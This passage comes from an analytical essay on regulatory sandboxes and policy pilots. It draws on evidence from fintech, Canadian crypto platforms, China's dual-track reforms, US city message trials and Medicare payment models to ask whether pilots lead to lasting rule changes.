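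Hubs also reach more firms. In a 2019 survey of financial regulators, hubs accepted an average of 170 applications and sandboxes 13, according to CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* CGAP, a partnership that promotes financial services for poor people, ran the survey with the World Bank. CGAP added that hubs complement sandboxes and do not necessarily replace them.

These figures count firms and effort, and a regulator can meet 170 firms without learning much from any of them. Hub staff will find out which rules confuse people and which ones firms think too expensive, but they cannot watch customers use a product that the rules forbid. They could have told the FCA that Tiller disliked the approval rule, but not how many customers act on a recommendation before an adviser has checked it. Hubs are even less able to answer the questions that pilot licences test. If technicians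 may not lawfully fit hearing aids, conversations cannot show how often they would miss an ear disease.

In British fintech, such cases seem to have been a minority. The firms interviewed said that the ordinary rules rarely made a test illegal, and that the sandbox mainly made testing cheaper. Cornelli and colleagues also found that firms gained less from entry if their chief executive had a background in law, which is consistent with advice being a large part of the help. So the claim about hubs is probably right for most of the questions firms bring. It is weakest for the few products that work well but are forbidden by the present rule, because these products give a regulator grounds to change the rule. A regulator short of money could run a hub for all firms and reserve live tests for these products.

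### Did half of the regulators change their rules?

One finding from the same survey appears to refute the sceptics. CGAP and the World Bank approached regulators in almost 50 countries, and 28 had replied when CGAP published the early results. Half of them said they had adopted regulatory changes in connection with "sandbox testing and similar initiatives", on matters such as crowdfunding, electronic money and the use of biometrics to identify customers.

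CGAP also reviewed public information about nearly 100 firms in 12 sandboxes and found little evidence that sandboxes had led to formal changes in regulation.

Both findings can be true, partly because the survey question was broad. "Similar initiatives" could include hubs and accelerators, programmes that coach young firms. Only 23 of the regulators surveyed had a sandbox, so some of those reporting a change may never have run one. Regulators might also have already planned some of the changes they reported making "in relation to" a test. Some respondents may have counted new guidance as a regulatory change, whereas CGAP was looking for amended regulations.

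The two findings also count different things: one counts regulators and the other counts firms. If 14 regulators, half the sample, had each run ten tests and changed one rule as a result of one of them, all 14 would report a change, but 126 of the 140 tests would have led to no rule change. A firm-by-firm review would mostly find those tests.

Neither source is ideal. Regulators who run a scheme have a reason to credit it with results, and those with results to report may have been more likely to reply. Lists of participating firms are poor evidence of rule changes. A researcher could learn more by asking each of the 14 or so regulators which rule it changed, then checking whether its published reasons for the change rely on a test.

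In the same survey, just over half of the regulators with a sandbox waived full licensing during a test, and most respondents required full authorisation when it ended. This also favours the sceptics, since it means that the firm usually adapts to the rules.

### Informal change and slow change

CGAP offered two explanations for the lack of formal change, and defenders of sandboxes can use both. A sandbox may lead officials to reinterpret an existing rule without amending it, and formal change may take longer than the studies ran.

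Reinterpreting a rule can matter, and Japan has a formal procedure for it, in which a firm asks the government whether a rule covers its plan. How much it matters depends on who can rely on the answer. Suppose a case officer decides that advisers may approve Tiller's recommendations in batches. If the FCA publishes this reading, every firm can use it, and it counts as guidance on the ladder of outcomes. If the reading stays in Tiller's file, outsiders can't easily tell it from a private favour, and the next firm has to ask again and may get a different answer. That firm may also worry about the enforcement officers, whom British firms found much less welcoming.

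The argument about time was strong in 2019. The FCA's sandbox was three years old, and most of the others had only just opened. A test takes about six months, and the regulator must then evaluate it, draft an amendment and consult, so most sandboxes could not have got that far. A year later, the World Bank's *Four years and counting* still described the lessons as developing. The Bank thought sandboxes could supply evidence for new rules but were no substitute for building permanent ones.

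The argument weakens as sandboxes age, but the evidence also becomes harder to interpret, because elections, scandals and foreign examples may have influenced a rule that changes eight years after a test. Sceptics also cannot treat the missing evidence as proof of their view. Allen herself wrote in 2025 that the available studies do not show how sandboxes have affected regulation more broadly, because they measure funding and patents.

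### Canada's crypto platforms

Canada's regulators have had more time with a sandbox than most. Its securities regulators are provincial and territorial, and coordinate through a council, the Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA). The CSA's sandbox was authorising firms by January 2018, according to its list of former participants. Crypto trading platforms, websites where people buy, sell and store cryptocurrencies, later became an important group of users.

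Sarro's *Sandbox Fictions* (2025), a summary of his longer study, traces what happened to the platforms. Broad prohibitions in securities law covered their business, so they had a reason to seek special treatment. The regulators granted it through their existing powers to waive or modify rules for individual firms. Each platform was supposed to test its service under these terms, leave the sandbox and then follow general rules, but the regulators went on using individual waivers long after the platforms had nominally left. When Sarro wrote, 19 platforms were operating under such waivers.

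The terms sometimes differed between platforms, and the regulators did not publicly explain why. They also did not always enforce the terms. In 2023 and 2024 they tolerated trading in stablecoins (crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value), even though they had publicly suggested that it breached the waivers. A newcomer could not have worked out from the published documents what the regulators would allow.

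Sarro credits the regulators with reducing the most serious risk to consumers, that a platform's managers would steal or lose their clients' assets. Canadians had reason to worry about this after QuadrigaCX, a domestic platform, collapsed in 2019. But the regulators tended to act only when a risk resembled one they knew from ordinary securities trading, or after it had caused enough harm to attract public attention. They learned less from supervising the platforms than regulators are supposed to learn from a sandbox. Regulatory capture or a shortage of people who understood the technology could explain this.

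Canada did produce some general guidance. Its regulators consulted on a framework for crypto trading platforms in 2019 and explained in 2021 how existing law applied to them, according to *Proposed Crypto Trading Platform Regulation Fee Model* (2026) by the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), the self-regulatory body that oversees investment dealers. But *Crypto Custody Compliance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McMillan, reports that platforms were still getting their exemptions case by case in March 2026. The exemptions now followed a standard form, which among other things required a platform to keep at least 80 per cent of its clients' crypto assets with an approved outside custodian.

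In February 2026 CIRO also published common requirements for storing these assets. It imposes them through the terms of each firm's membership. CIRO (2026) argued that this lets it respond quickly to risks exposed by past failures in the crypto sector. That is a fair point, because crypto changes fast and a detailed rule from 2019 might be outdated by now. McMillan describes the requirements as interim, with permanent rules expected later.

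Canadian regulators still admit new kinds of business one firm at a time. In July 2026 the Ontario Securities Commission allowed an American company, zerohash, to trade certain stablecoins with Canadian clients without registering as a dealer. Cassels' *Stablecoins, Different Route* (2026) calls it the first relief of its kind. CIRO does not expect most of the platforms to be registered members until April 2028, nine years after the first consultation.

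The regulators have adopted a general rule for one part of the crypto business. In *Canadian securities regulators publish amendments pertaining to investment funds*, the CSA announced permanent rules on which crypto assets a public investment fund may hold and how it must store them. 3iQ, which manages one such fund, had passed through the sandbox in January 2018, so the sandbox may have helped produce the rules. But the CSA did not mention the sandbox in the announcement, and regulators had other reasons to write such rules, including the growth of the market.

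For the platforms, the outcome lies between a renewed waiver and general guidance. A new platform can apply, and the standard form gives it some idea of what to expect. But it must still ask for permission to trade because it cannot rely on a general rule. Sarro asks when regulators should have to replace individual waivers with general rules. An expiry date on the waiver does not force them to, because they can renew it.

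## The gradualist view: change can last because incumbents lose nothing at first

Sceptics explain how a regulator can renew waivers for years without writing a general rule, while gradualists focus more on who would oppose one. An audiologist who expects to lose patients to licensed technicians will oppose the licence however well the pilot goes. If the reform doesn't reduce her income at first, she has much less reason to oppose it. By the time it does, there may be too many licensed technicians and customers for anyone to abolish the licence.

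Much of this theory comes from economists who studied how socialist countries introduced markets. Roland's *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics* (2001) contrasts two schools. One wanted governments to use the brief political opportunity after the fall of communism to introduce all the main reforms at once and make them irreversible. The other, which he favours, wanted governments to start with reforms likely to win support, drop what failed, and let new businesses outgrow the old state firms. His comparison gives the gradualists an advantage, as he partly admits, because it compares their view after ten years of hindsight with their opponents' view at the start of the transition.

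### Keeping the old quota

Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland make the case for protecting incumbents from losses in *Reform without Losers* (2000), which interprets China's reforms. Under central planning, a state enterprise had to deliver a fixed quantity of goods at a fixed price to particular buyers, who had a right to receive them. In the 1980s China kept many of these obligations but let enterprises sell whatever else they produced at market prices. This arrangement is the best-known example of dual-track reform.

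Suppose a steel mill must deliver 100 tonnes a year to a tractor factory at 50 yuan a tonne. It could make another 40 tonnes at a cost of 70 yuan each. Small workshops would pay up to 90, but the plan allots them no steel. The government then lets the mill sell its extra steel freely to the workshops, and they settle on 80 yuan. The table compares this with a reform that abolishes the quota, so that the factory has to pay 80 yuan too.

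| Yearly gain or loss, in yuan | Dual track | All steel at the market price |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor factory | 0 | −3,000 |
| Steel mill | +400 | +3,400 |
| Workshops | +400 | +400 |
| Total | +800 | +800 |

Sparing the factory does not reduce the economy's total gain. The factory has no reason to resist the dual track, whereas it would fight hard against the other reform. If the factory values some of its steel at less than 80 yuan, it can resell that steel to a workshop, and both will be better off.

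All this requires the state to enforce the old contract, because the mill would rather sell everything at 80. If it quietly withholds ten tonnes from the factory and sells them to workshops, it makes 300 yuan more and the factory has to buy replacements at the market price. In *Dual track reforms*, Che and Facchini (2007) modelled a government with incomplete control over the old system and found that people would exploit the gap between the two tracks. This could waste resources, hurt some of those the reform was meant to spare, or both.

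In *Chinese Transition Paths*, Bramall thinks the price gap did serious damage in China. People who could buy goods cheaply from the state sector resold them at much higher prices and became a wealthy class living off the difference. He traces much of China's inequality of wealth to this trade. His objection is consistent with the table if the resellers were entitled to the goods, since they could get rich without making anyone else worse off than before the reform. But if an official sold steel that the plan had promised to the tractor factory, the reform left the factory worse off.

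A profession's exclusive right is harder to preserve than a quota. The government can deliver the factory's 100 tonnes however large the market grows, but licensing even one technician ends audiologists' exclusive right to fit hearing aids. A legislature can at most protect audiologists' income, for example by letting technicians work only in districts without an audiologist or by guaranteeing audiologists their existing public contracts at the old fee. Technicians would then mainly serve people who would otherwise have gone without a hearing aid.

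### Adding a rule without repealing the old one

Political scientists have a related idea called layering, in which lawmakers add new rules beside old ones and repeal nothing. In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen expect layering when defenders of the old rule can block its repeal but not additions to it. The people who apply the rule must also have little room to reinterpret it, so that reformers need new wording.

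A legislature might keep the section of a statute that reserves hearing-aid fitting for audiologists and add a section that lets licensed technicians fit simple aids for adults. No audiologist would lose her licence. But over twenty years, most adults might switch to technicians, and audiologists might concentrate on children and difficult cases. The old section would still be in force but would govern much less of the work. The new section could pass all four tests of durability, none of which requires repealing the old rule.

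Layering describes how lawmakers write a change and dual-track reform describes whom it spares, so a layered change can still hurt incumbents. For example, a new section that let anyone fit any hearing aid would leave the old text untouched but could ruin many audiologists. A milder addition creates a boundary that people will argue about. Audiologists who failed to stop the technicians' section could still press for a narrow definition of a "simple" aid.

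### A vote that fails although most would gain

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone knows who would lose from a reform. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed that people may also reject a good reform because they do not know whether they will benefit from it.

In a hypothetical vote, 100 clinic owners decide whether technicians may fit hearing aids. Forty of them run large clinics and know that they would each gain 1 by employing technicians. The other 60 run small clinics. Of these, 20 would also gain 1 each, while 40 would each lose 1 to cheaper competitors. The owners of small clinics know these totals but don't know which group they belong to.

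If the owners knew how they would fare, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40. Without that knowledge, each of the 60 small owners has a one-in-three chance of gaining 1 and a two-in-three chance of losing 1. Her expected gain is (20 − 40) ÷ 60, or −1/3, so she votes against the reform. It fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 owners would have benefited and the group would have gained 20 overall.

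Everyone in this example is rational and no more cautious than usual. The small owners judge the reform by its average effect on their group, and the 40 losers outweigh the 20 winners. Fernandez and Rodrik say the argument also works without formal votes if a government follows the wishes of a middling interest group, as long as no mechanism turns the strength of people's preferences into decisions without cost.

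The same uncertainty can lead voters to pass a bad reform. In another of their examples, recast for 100 voters, 10 know that they will gain. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 each and 70 will lose 0.067 each. The expected gain for each of the 90 is slightly positive, about 0.015, so everyone votes for a reform that leaves 70 of them worse off. Over time, though, uncertainty favours the status quo, because those 70 soon find out that they have lost and can repeal the reform, while the clinic owners who rejected a good reform learn nothing and will reject it again next year for the same reason.

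Fernandez and Rodrik point to trade reforms in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments imposed these reforms against the wishes of businesses, which later became the reforms' strongest defenders. That fits the theory, though some of the shift in business opinion may have occurred because firms that lost out closed, leaving the winners to speak for business.

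One remedy is for the winners to compensate the losers. If each of the 60 winning owners paid two thirds of her gain into a fund, the fund could repay the 40 losers in full. But the 60 would then be a majority and could vote to stop paying, so the small owners have reason to distrust the promise.

Dual-track reform tries to prevent the loss. If a guarantee of existing contracts kept the 40 losers at zero without reducing anyone's gain, a small owner's expected gain would become 20 ÷ 60, or +1/3, and all 100 owners would vote in favour. The guarantee is also a promise that a later majority could break, but it may be easier to believe than a promise of new payments because it continues an arrangement that officials already run and everyone can observe. The guarantee will not work where the reform's gains come mostly from the losers, because protecting them would then leave little for anyone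 else.

### Why the same people may oppose the pilot

A pilot could solve the clinic owners' problem by showing who gains. Suppose a trial in one county finds that small clinics do well if they are far from the nearest competitor and badly otherwise. Each owner can now tell from a map which group she is in. The 20 owners who would gain vote with the 40 large clinics, and the reform passes by 60 votes to 40.

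Fernandez and Rodrik do not discuss pilots, but their arithmetic implies that the owners would reject one by 60 votes to 40 if they voted on whether to hold it. Before the trial, a small owner can work out that it will lead to the reform. She still has a two-in-three chance of being among the losers, so the pilot is worth −1/3 to her, the same as the reform itself.

An agency with the power to run a trial can get round this by starting it without a vote. It may also learn something about the winners and losers without a trial. *Efficiency vs. equity concerns in regulatory sandboxes* (Crampes and Estache, 2023) argues that regulators should use simple economic models to estimate how an innovation would distribute gains and losses before they design the test. Regulators have mostly consulted interested parties, which can miss people who were not invited.

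In one of their examples, the British energy regulator, Ofgem, let two electricity distributors try a new way of pricing connections for on-street car chargers in 2021. Normally, whoever installs a charger that requires a stronger grid pays a share of the cost of strengthening it. The distributors wanted to find the discount that would attract investment. Someone else has to cover that discount, quite possibly the distributors' other customers. A model could estimate that cost beforehand, and the regulator could then decide whether to protect those customers during the trial.

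Good news from a pilot can also reduce support among people who do not yet know how they will fare. Willems (2012) makes this argument in *Essays on optimal experimentation*, in a chapter based on joint work with Sweder van Wijnbergen. Suppose 100 people know that 68 of them will gain from a reform and 32 will lose, by equal amounts, but not who will gain. At first they all support it. The government reforms one group after another, starting with the winners. After 36 people have gained, the 64 still waiting know that 32 of them will lose, so their expected gain has fallen to zero. Willems assumes that people in this position oppose the reform, so it now loses by 64 to 36, even though everyone it has reached is better off.

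Revealing losers has the opposite effect. Among the clinic owners, a pilot that identified 11 of the small owners who would gain would give the reform 51 votes, while the remaining small owners would become more pessimistic. A pilot that identified 21 of the losers would leave 39 owners uncertain. Because 20 of those 39 would gain, each would expect a small gain, and the reform would pass by 79 votes to 21.

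This effect is strongest when people are confident about the total number of winners. If they are unsure whether the reform works, early successes can raise their estimate of how many people will gain. But successes will not reassure them if they suspect that the government picked the likely winners first, as they might when a sandbox admits the most promising applicants.

Willems suggests that China avoided the problem by reforming region by region. It set up special economic zones in Shenzhen, Zhuhai, Shantou and Xiamen in 1980. Many Chinese regions resembled small versions of the whole economy, so people elsewhere could see which kinds of workers and businesses gained. China's household registration system, which restricts where people may live, kept likely winners from moving to the zones in large numbers and skewing the comparison. But the zones were not typical. Shenzhen borders Hong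 Kong, whose investors had an obvious interest in it. Chinese citizens also did not vote on the reforms, so the case is better evidence of what people can learn from a pilot than of how a pilot wins a majority.

### Being able to go back

The small clinic owners had nothing to gain from a trial because they already knew how many people would win and lose. But a trial can save people from a bad reform when nobody knows whether the reform will work.

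Suppose people think a reform is equally likely to gain them 10 or lose them 14. They reject it because they would lose 2 on average. Now suppose they can try it for a year and abandon it if it fails, losing only 3. Being able to go back turns the average loss of 2 into an average gain of 3.5, so they accept the trial.

Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled a government that chooses the speed and order of its reforms when the overall result and its effect on individuals are uncertain. They found that gradual packages may be easier to start, and that the best order creates supporters for the next step. In Roland's later account, a government starts with a popular reform that will not work properly without a less popular one. People who have benefited from the first may then accept the second to keep their gains. For instance, a state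 could license technicians and two years later ask clinics to pay for inspecting their work. Patients who like the cheaper fittings would then have a reason to support the inspections.

However, people are reluctant to invest in a reform that may be reversed. Suppose a technician's course costs 20,000 and raises her earnings by 6,000 a year. She would recover the cost in under four years with a permanent licence, but a three-year pilot returns only 18,000, so she doesn't enrol. The state ends up testing the licence on the few people who expect it to last. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, voters can even reject a temporary reform that they would have accepted as permanent, because they cannot recover the cost of changing jobs.

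Dewatripont and Roland see an opposing effect, in which gradual reform encourages investment. Investors may wait to see whether a sweeping reform survives if it looks risky, and a gradual one gives them less reason to wait. The working-paper version (Dewatripont and Roland, 1993) adds that the stronger investment that results can make a gradual reform harder to reverse later. A comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's article, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), argues similarly that once any reform starts, people move into the activities that benefit from it and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known beforehand how they would fare.

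The designer of a pilot scheme therefore wants the public to feel that it can reverse the change and the participants to feel safe enough to invest. One compromise would let technicians who joined the pilot keep practising for ten years even if the state issued no more licences. They would recover the cost of the course, but they would also be protected from new competitors and so have some reason to hope that the state did not resume licensing.

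### Winners who want to stop halfway

Joel Hellman made this kind of interest central to his account of post-communist reform in *Winners Take All* (1998). He thought the greater danger to reform came from those who had done well, including managers who had taken over state firms, bankers who profited from distorted financial markets, and local officials who kept competitors out. Many economists had worried instead that workers and pensioners hurt by the early reforms would vote to reverse them.

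In the steel example, a trader who can buy at the plan price and sell at the market price makes 30 yuan a tonne. Either strict planning or a single free price would end his business, so he wants the reform to stay where it is, and his profits give him the means to lobby for that. A firm with a waiver its rivals cannot get is in much the same position.

Hellman compared post-communist countries and found that those with broader coalitions and more frequent changes of government tended to reform further. This counts against the view that reformers need protection from angry voters, and it fits his own view that political competition makes it harder for early winners to control policy. The countries also differed in other ways, including how likely they were to join the EU, so political competition may not explain all of the difference in reform.

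Gradualists accept that some partial reforms stall, but Roland replies that whether they do depends on which reform comes first. He also finds a contradiction in the case for doing everything at once. Its supporters often say that reforms need one another to work. If so, a half-finished reform should be unstable, and the government will have to continue or reverse it, which contradicts the claim that it will get stuck.

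Roland's argument holds for reforms that work badly for everyone until they are complete. But a partial reform that harms the country may last if it greatly benefits the people who influence the next decision, as two prices benefit the steel trader. Canada's crypto platforms operated for years under individual waivers, which also suggests that partial reforms can be fairly stable.

The 40 technicians in a licensing pilot would want permanent licences, but they might prefer a tight limit on numbers to competition from 400 more technicians. The state can reduce this danger by admitting everyone who qualifies during the pilot, so that no small group gets used to having the market to itself.

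### Whether the new track can grow by itself

Incumbents may also accept a pilot because it is too small to be worth fighting. Suppose each technician reduces audiologists' combined income by 20,000 a year, and a campaign to stop the licence would cost them 3 million. A pilot with 40 technicians costs them 800,000 a year, so they let it run. With more than 150 technicians, a single year's losses exceed the cost of the campaign, and with 400 they reach 8 million. Three years of the pilot without a complaint would therefore give the legislature very little evidence of how audiologists would react to a general rule.

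Audiologists who thought ahead would fight the pilot at the start, unless they expected they could stop it later. A limit on numbers and an expiry date make them confident that they can. The features that make a pilot easy to start can therefore also help incumbents block the rule that should follow it.

Under China's dual track, by contrast, the old quotas stayed roughly fixed while production for the market grew. If the steel mill and its new competitors raised their combined output from 140 tonnes to 400, the factory's quota would fall from 71 per cent of that output to 25 per cent without the factory agreeing to anything. The planned track's share shrank this way for many goods, and China later abolished most of the track. By then fewer people had much to lose from its removal, and many more depended on the market.

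A licensing pilot could copy this by protecting the work audiologists already have and letting anyone who passes the technicians' exam enter the rest of the market. Incumbents would be safe at first but could not cap the number of newcomers. If the new licences instead needed approval from a board with an audiologist majority, the early protection would mainly give audiologists time to organise. Experimentalists would then want a penalty default, so that audiologists lost something by refusing approval. The gradualist case for omitting that penalty depends on the new track being able to grow without the incumbents' consent.

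## Whether good results persuade those who make the rules

Even if a pilot goes well and no incumbent objects, someone in government has to read the results and act on them. Experimentalists think published comparisons make the results harder to ignore, and gradualists hope a trial will show people whether they stand to gain. Both groups assume that evidence affects the decision. Few researchers have checked this, because data on what happened to measures after their trials are scarce.

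### Letters that worked and then stopped

Some of the best data come from American cities. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public services, opened a North American office in 2015 and helped city departments test letters, emails and text messages. In one trial, people with unpaid traffic fines received either the usual letter or a simpler one, and the researchers compared how many in each group paid within three months.

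DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 of these randomised trials in 30 cities, including the failures. Over a year from March 2021, in about four exchanges with each department, they asked whether it still sent the message and requested a current copy, which they compared with the versions in the trial. They counted a trial as adopted if the department had used one of the new versions at any time afterwards. This definition is generous because it includes departments that later dropped the new version.

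The conditions also favoured adoption. The messages were cheap, the departments had helped write them, and the cities had dealt with most legal and political objections before the trials began. Even so, departments adopted a new version after only 20 of the 73 trials (27 per cent).

The strength of the results made little difference to adoption. Departments adopted a new version after 30 per cent of the trials that found a statistically significant improvement, and after 25 per cent of the rest. They adopted larger improvements somewhat more often than smaller ones, but this could be due to chance.

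A much better predictor was whether the city had already been sending some version of the message before the trial. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Trials after which the city adopted a new version | Significant improvement | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| City already sent the message | 9 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
| Message was new | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 |

Departments usually kept an improved version of a letter they already sent, but they usually dropped a new letter, however well it had worked. They abandoned two new messages that had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points. The contrast is large, although some of the groups compared are small.

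DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia. Changing the wording of a letter that goes out every year takes little work, because the letter already has a budget and somebody responsible for sending it. For a new letter, somebody has to arrange both after the trial. The gap was just as large for emails and texts, which cost almost nothing to send, so postage does not explain it. It also appeared between trials within the same city, so it is unlikely that the adopting cities were simply better run. When the researchers asked city officials what would help them adopt successful messages, the officials rated support from senior decision-makers as most helpful, and stronger evidence and reminders as least helpful.

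The same distinction applies to pilots of rules. To let advisers approve Tiller's recommendations within 48 hours, the FCA would change the wording of a requirement it already enforces. A technicians' licence is more like a new letter, because someone has to set an exam, keep a register and investigate complaints. If temporary staff do this during the pilot, the work stops when they leave, however well the technicians fitted hearing aids. The state could avoid this by giving the work to the existing audiology board from the start, but the board's members might use their position to keep technicians out.

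Officials also pass over good evidence for reasons other than inertia. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) argues that policymakers pursue several goals at once and may reject the option with the best evidence because it does badly on another goal. In the city trials, the departments had already screened out most options with that problem. A legislature considering a new licence would have more to weigh, including the views of audiologists in each member's district.

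### Favourable places and extra effort

China's central government has tested policies on a much larger scale. For *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2025) used 19,812 government documents to build a database of 633 experiments started by 98 central ministries and commissions since 1980, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same title. About 54 per cent of the experiments led to a national roll-out, twice the adoption rate in the American cities. But a ministry that designs a policy and arranges its trial may already intend to adopt it, so the higher rate does not show that Chinese officials pay more attention to evidence.

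Wang and Yang's main concern is the quality of that evidence. The working-paper version of *Policy Experimentation in China* reports that more than 80 per cent of the experiments took place in areas more economically developed than the rest of the country. It attributes much of this to conflicting incentives at different levels of government. Local politicians also worked unusually hard to make the experiments succeed, and those with better prospects of promotion spent more public money on them. This extra spending disappeared when a policy was extended nationwide.

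Good pilot results can mislead a ministry, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose licensing technicians would help 5 more people per 1,000 get a hearing aid in an average county, and 8 in a rich one, where more people can afford the aids. The ministry tests the licence in rich counties. Local officials who want to impress it pay for extra clinics, which help another 3 people per 1,000, so the measured gain is 11. The ministry considers the licence worth its cost if the gain is at least 7, so it adopts the licence nationally and gets 5. Even if its analysts allowed for the counties' wealth, they would still expect 8 and make the same mistake. To correct for the extra clinics, they would have to know about them and be able to estimate how much they had helped.

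Wang and Yang conclude that the central government does not fully allow for either problem when it interprets results. Experiments in favourable places were substantially more likely to lead to national policies, according to a Cato Institute brief on the study (2022). This may be partly because ministries sent the policies they already favoured to places where they would look good. Either way, the results that preceded a national roll-out were often better than the rest of the country could expect. The areas that most resembled the test sites also gained most from the national policies, which suggests that the experiments steered policy towards what suited richer places.

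This weakens Willems's argument that people elsewhere in China could learn from regional experiments, since they could learn much less if ministries chose unusually rich regions and local officials spent unusually large amounts there. A state testing a technicians' licence could reduce both problems by choosing counties by lot and limiting their spending to what the state would spend in every county.

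### When the authority exists but the results do not

A rule may stay the same after a pilot because nobody has the authority to change it or because the results are poor. An American programme helps separate these explanations because Congress settled the question of authority in advance.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation to test new ways of paying for and delivering care in federal health programmes. It has worked mostly on Medicare, which mainly insures people aged 65 and over. In one of its models, groups of doctors and hospitals shared the savings if they spent less than a target on their patients, and shared the excess cost if they spent more.

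The health secretary may expand a successful model nationwide "through rulemaking", according to the law quoted in *CMMI Model Certifications* by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Congress does not have to pass another law, but the secretary must expect the model to reduce spending without reducing quality, or to improve quality without increasing spending. CMS's chief actuary must also certify that the expansion would not increase net spending, and the expansion must not limit patients' benefits. In 2016 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates costs for Congress, told a House committee that this power was a change from earlier Medicare trials. At the time, the office expected CMS's innovation centre to save about $34 billion over ten years.

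The savings have been disappointing. CBO (2023) reviewed evaluations of 49 models that the centre started in its first decade. Six had produced statistically significant savings, and the government had certified four models for expansion. By March 2026 the centre had operated 70 models, and the government had still certified only four, according to *CMS Innovation Center*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

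Most of the models seem to have stalled because they lacked good results. Only two of the models with significant savings remained uncertified. Savings are an imperfect measure of good results, because a model could also qualify by improving care at no extra cost, and CBO did not assess quality. Giving the secretary more power would probably have added few national programmes, unless Congress had also accepted weaker evidence.

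The power was useful for the models that succeeded. One, which required ambulance companies to get approval before taking patients on repeated non-emergency trips, saved about $1.1 billion in its first five years. The government certified it in 2018, four years after it began, and it covered every state by August 2022. Officials wrote parts of another, the Pioneer model for groups of doctors and hospitals, into Medicare's permanent rules and then closed the pilot. Providers that had never joined the pilot could use those rules, which is close to what supporters of pilots hope for.

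Certification did not guarantee that a model would keep working. A programme to prevent diabetes by coaching people on diet and exercise saved about $10 million in its first three years, and the government certified it in 2016. By 2021 only 4,848 people had taken part in the expanded version, and evaluators had found no evidence that it saved money. With so few participants, they might have missed a small saving, but such low enrolment in a national programme would itself count against it on the test of use in practice.

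CBO estimated that the centre had added a net $5.4 billion to federal spending between 2011 and 2020. The models without certification had increased spending by about $8 billion, including the cost of running the tests, while the certified ones had saved $2.6 billion. CBO's original method would have predicted a net saving of $2.8 billion for the same period.

CBO gave several reasons for the difference. Nearly all the models were voluntary, so doctors and hospitals could join the ones they expected to profit from and leave if they lost money. The centre might also offer more generous terms to keep them, which reduced the savings. Some providers also joined several models whose incentives conflicted.

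The $5.4 billion does not show that the testing was a mistake. A model that fails in a pilot may spare Medicare a much more expensive failure across the country, and CBO's total does not include that benefit. A successful model can also keep saving money for years after its test. CBO expected the centre's second decade to add only $1.3 billion to spending, with annual savings eventually exceeding annual costs. It warned that these estimates were very uncertain, and its earlier forecasts are a good reason to heed that warning.

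### Pilots of policies already chosen

Governments sometimes adopt a policy after a pilot without waiting for the evidence. Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015) examined three English health and social care programmes from the mid-2000s in *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences*. They interviewed 31 officials, evaluators and local managers, and reviewed more than 50 policy documents.

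The clearest case involved individual budgets, which let people who needed social care choose and buy their own services. In 2006 the government began testing them in 13 local authorities, with a randomised trial to compare them with the usual arrangements. That October, before any results were available, the new care minister, Ivan Lewis, announced that individual budgets would become national policy. The local authorities then had to prepare to offer them to everyone while explaining to people in the control group why they had to wait.

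The pilot could no longer influence whether the government adopted individual budgets, but it could still shape how they worked. Nobody had a reliable way to turn a person's needs into a sum that the council could afford, so officials and pilot sites had to develop one.

The second programme tested equipment for monitoring patients at home, in a trial with more than 6,000 participants. During the trial, the health department also paid for a network that encouraged local health bodies to invest in the same technology. The department was already largely convinced and wanted the technology used more widely, but some of the professionals who would carry out the policy were resisting. Interviewees told Ettelt and colleagues that a major reason for such a large trial was to convince these professionals.

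The third programme funded local projects to keep older people out of hospital. Its managers first wanted to learn from a wide range of approaches, but officials later asked the evaluators to measure the whole programme's effect. By then it was too late to select control groups, so the evaluators had to construct a comparison from a national household survey. There were more than 600 projects, and a council could not tell from their average effect which one to copy.

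Ettelt and colleagues conclude that governments run pilots for reasons that include testing whether a policy works, starting to introduce it, showing others how to do it, and solving practical problems. These aims can conflict, because a fair test requires real doubt about the answer, while a demonstration works best in a place that is likely to succeed. If a government picks its most capable councils to show others how to run a programme, it should not use their results to predict what an average council would achieve.

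Three programmes are too few to show how often ministers decide before the results arrive. Ettelt and colleagues also chose programmes with extensive independent evaluations, which officials were comfortable discussing. That makes the early announcement on individual budgets more striking, because it came despite a serious trial. An undecided sponsor could state before the pilot starts what result would make it abandon the policy.

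### From government trials to sandboxes

None of these adoption rates is a good estimate for sandboxes. Deciding to send a reworded letter, roll out a Chinese ministry's policy or expand a Medicare payment model is different from deciding to change a rule that private firms must follow. In most of these cases, the government was also testing something it could adopt itself, whereas a sandbox tests a firm's product.

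Misleadingly good results are probably a problem for sandboxes too. A regulator that chooses promising firms resembles a Chinese ministry that chooses rich regions, and a start-up that assigns its best staff to a six-month test resembles a local politician hoping for promotion. Medicare's experience with volunteers is also relevant, because sandboxes are voluntary. Tiller might answer every complaint within an hour during its test because it wants the FCA to lift its restrictions. That would be weak evidence of how it would treat customers two years later.

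The lesson about inertia carries over only partly, though it has some support outside the American cities. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study of 41 development projects funded by the American aid agency. Projects that used existing distribution networks were three times as likely to spread widely as those that had to build their own. The existing networks may also have been cheaper, so inertia may not fully explain the difference.

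Unlike a letter, which somebody has to send every year, an amended rule stays in force until somebody changes it. Inertia makes it hard to turn a waiver into a general rule, but it protects the rule once a government has adopted it. Inertia protects a new licence less, because the state may stop paying for the exams even if the law remains.

Sandboxes also have participants with a commercial interest in the outcome. A firm whose product cannot be sold under the present rule has a strong reason to remind the regulator of its results, whereas no company stood to profit if a city kept its new letter about traffic fines. Regulators may therefore be less likely to forget sandbox evidence. However, a firm that wants to keep its head start may press for a renewed waiver rather than a rule change.

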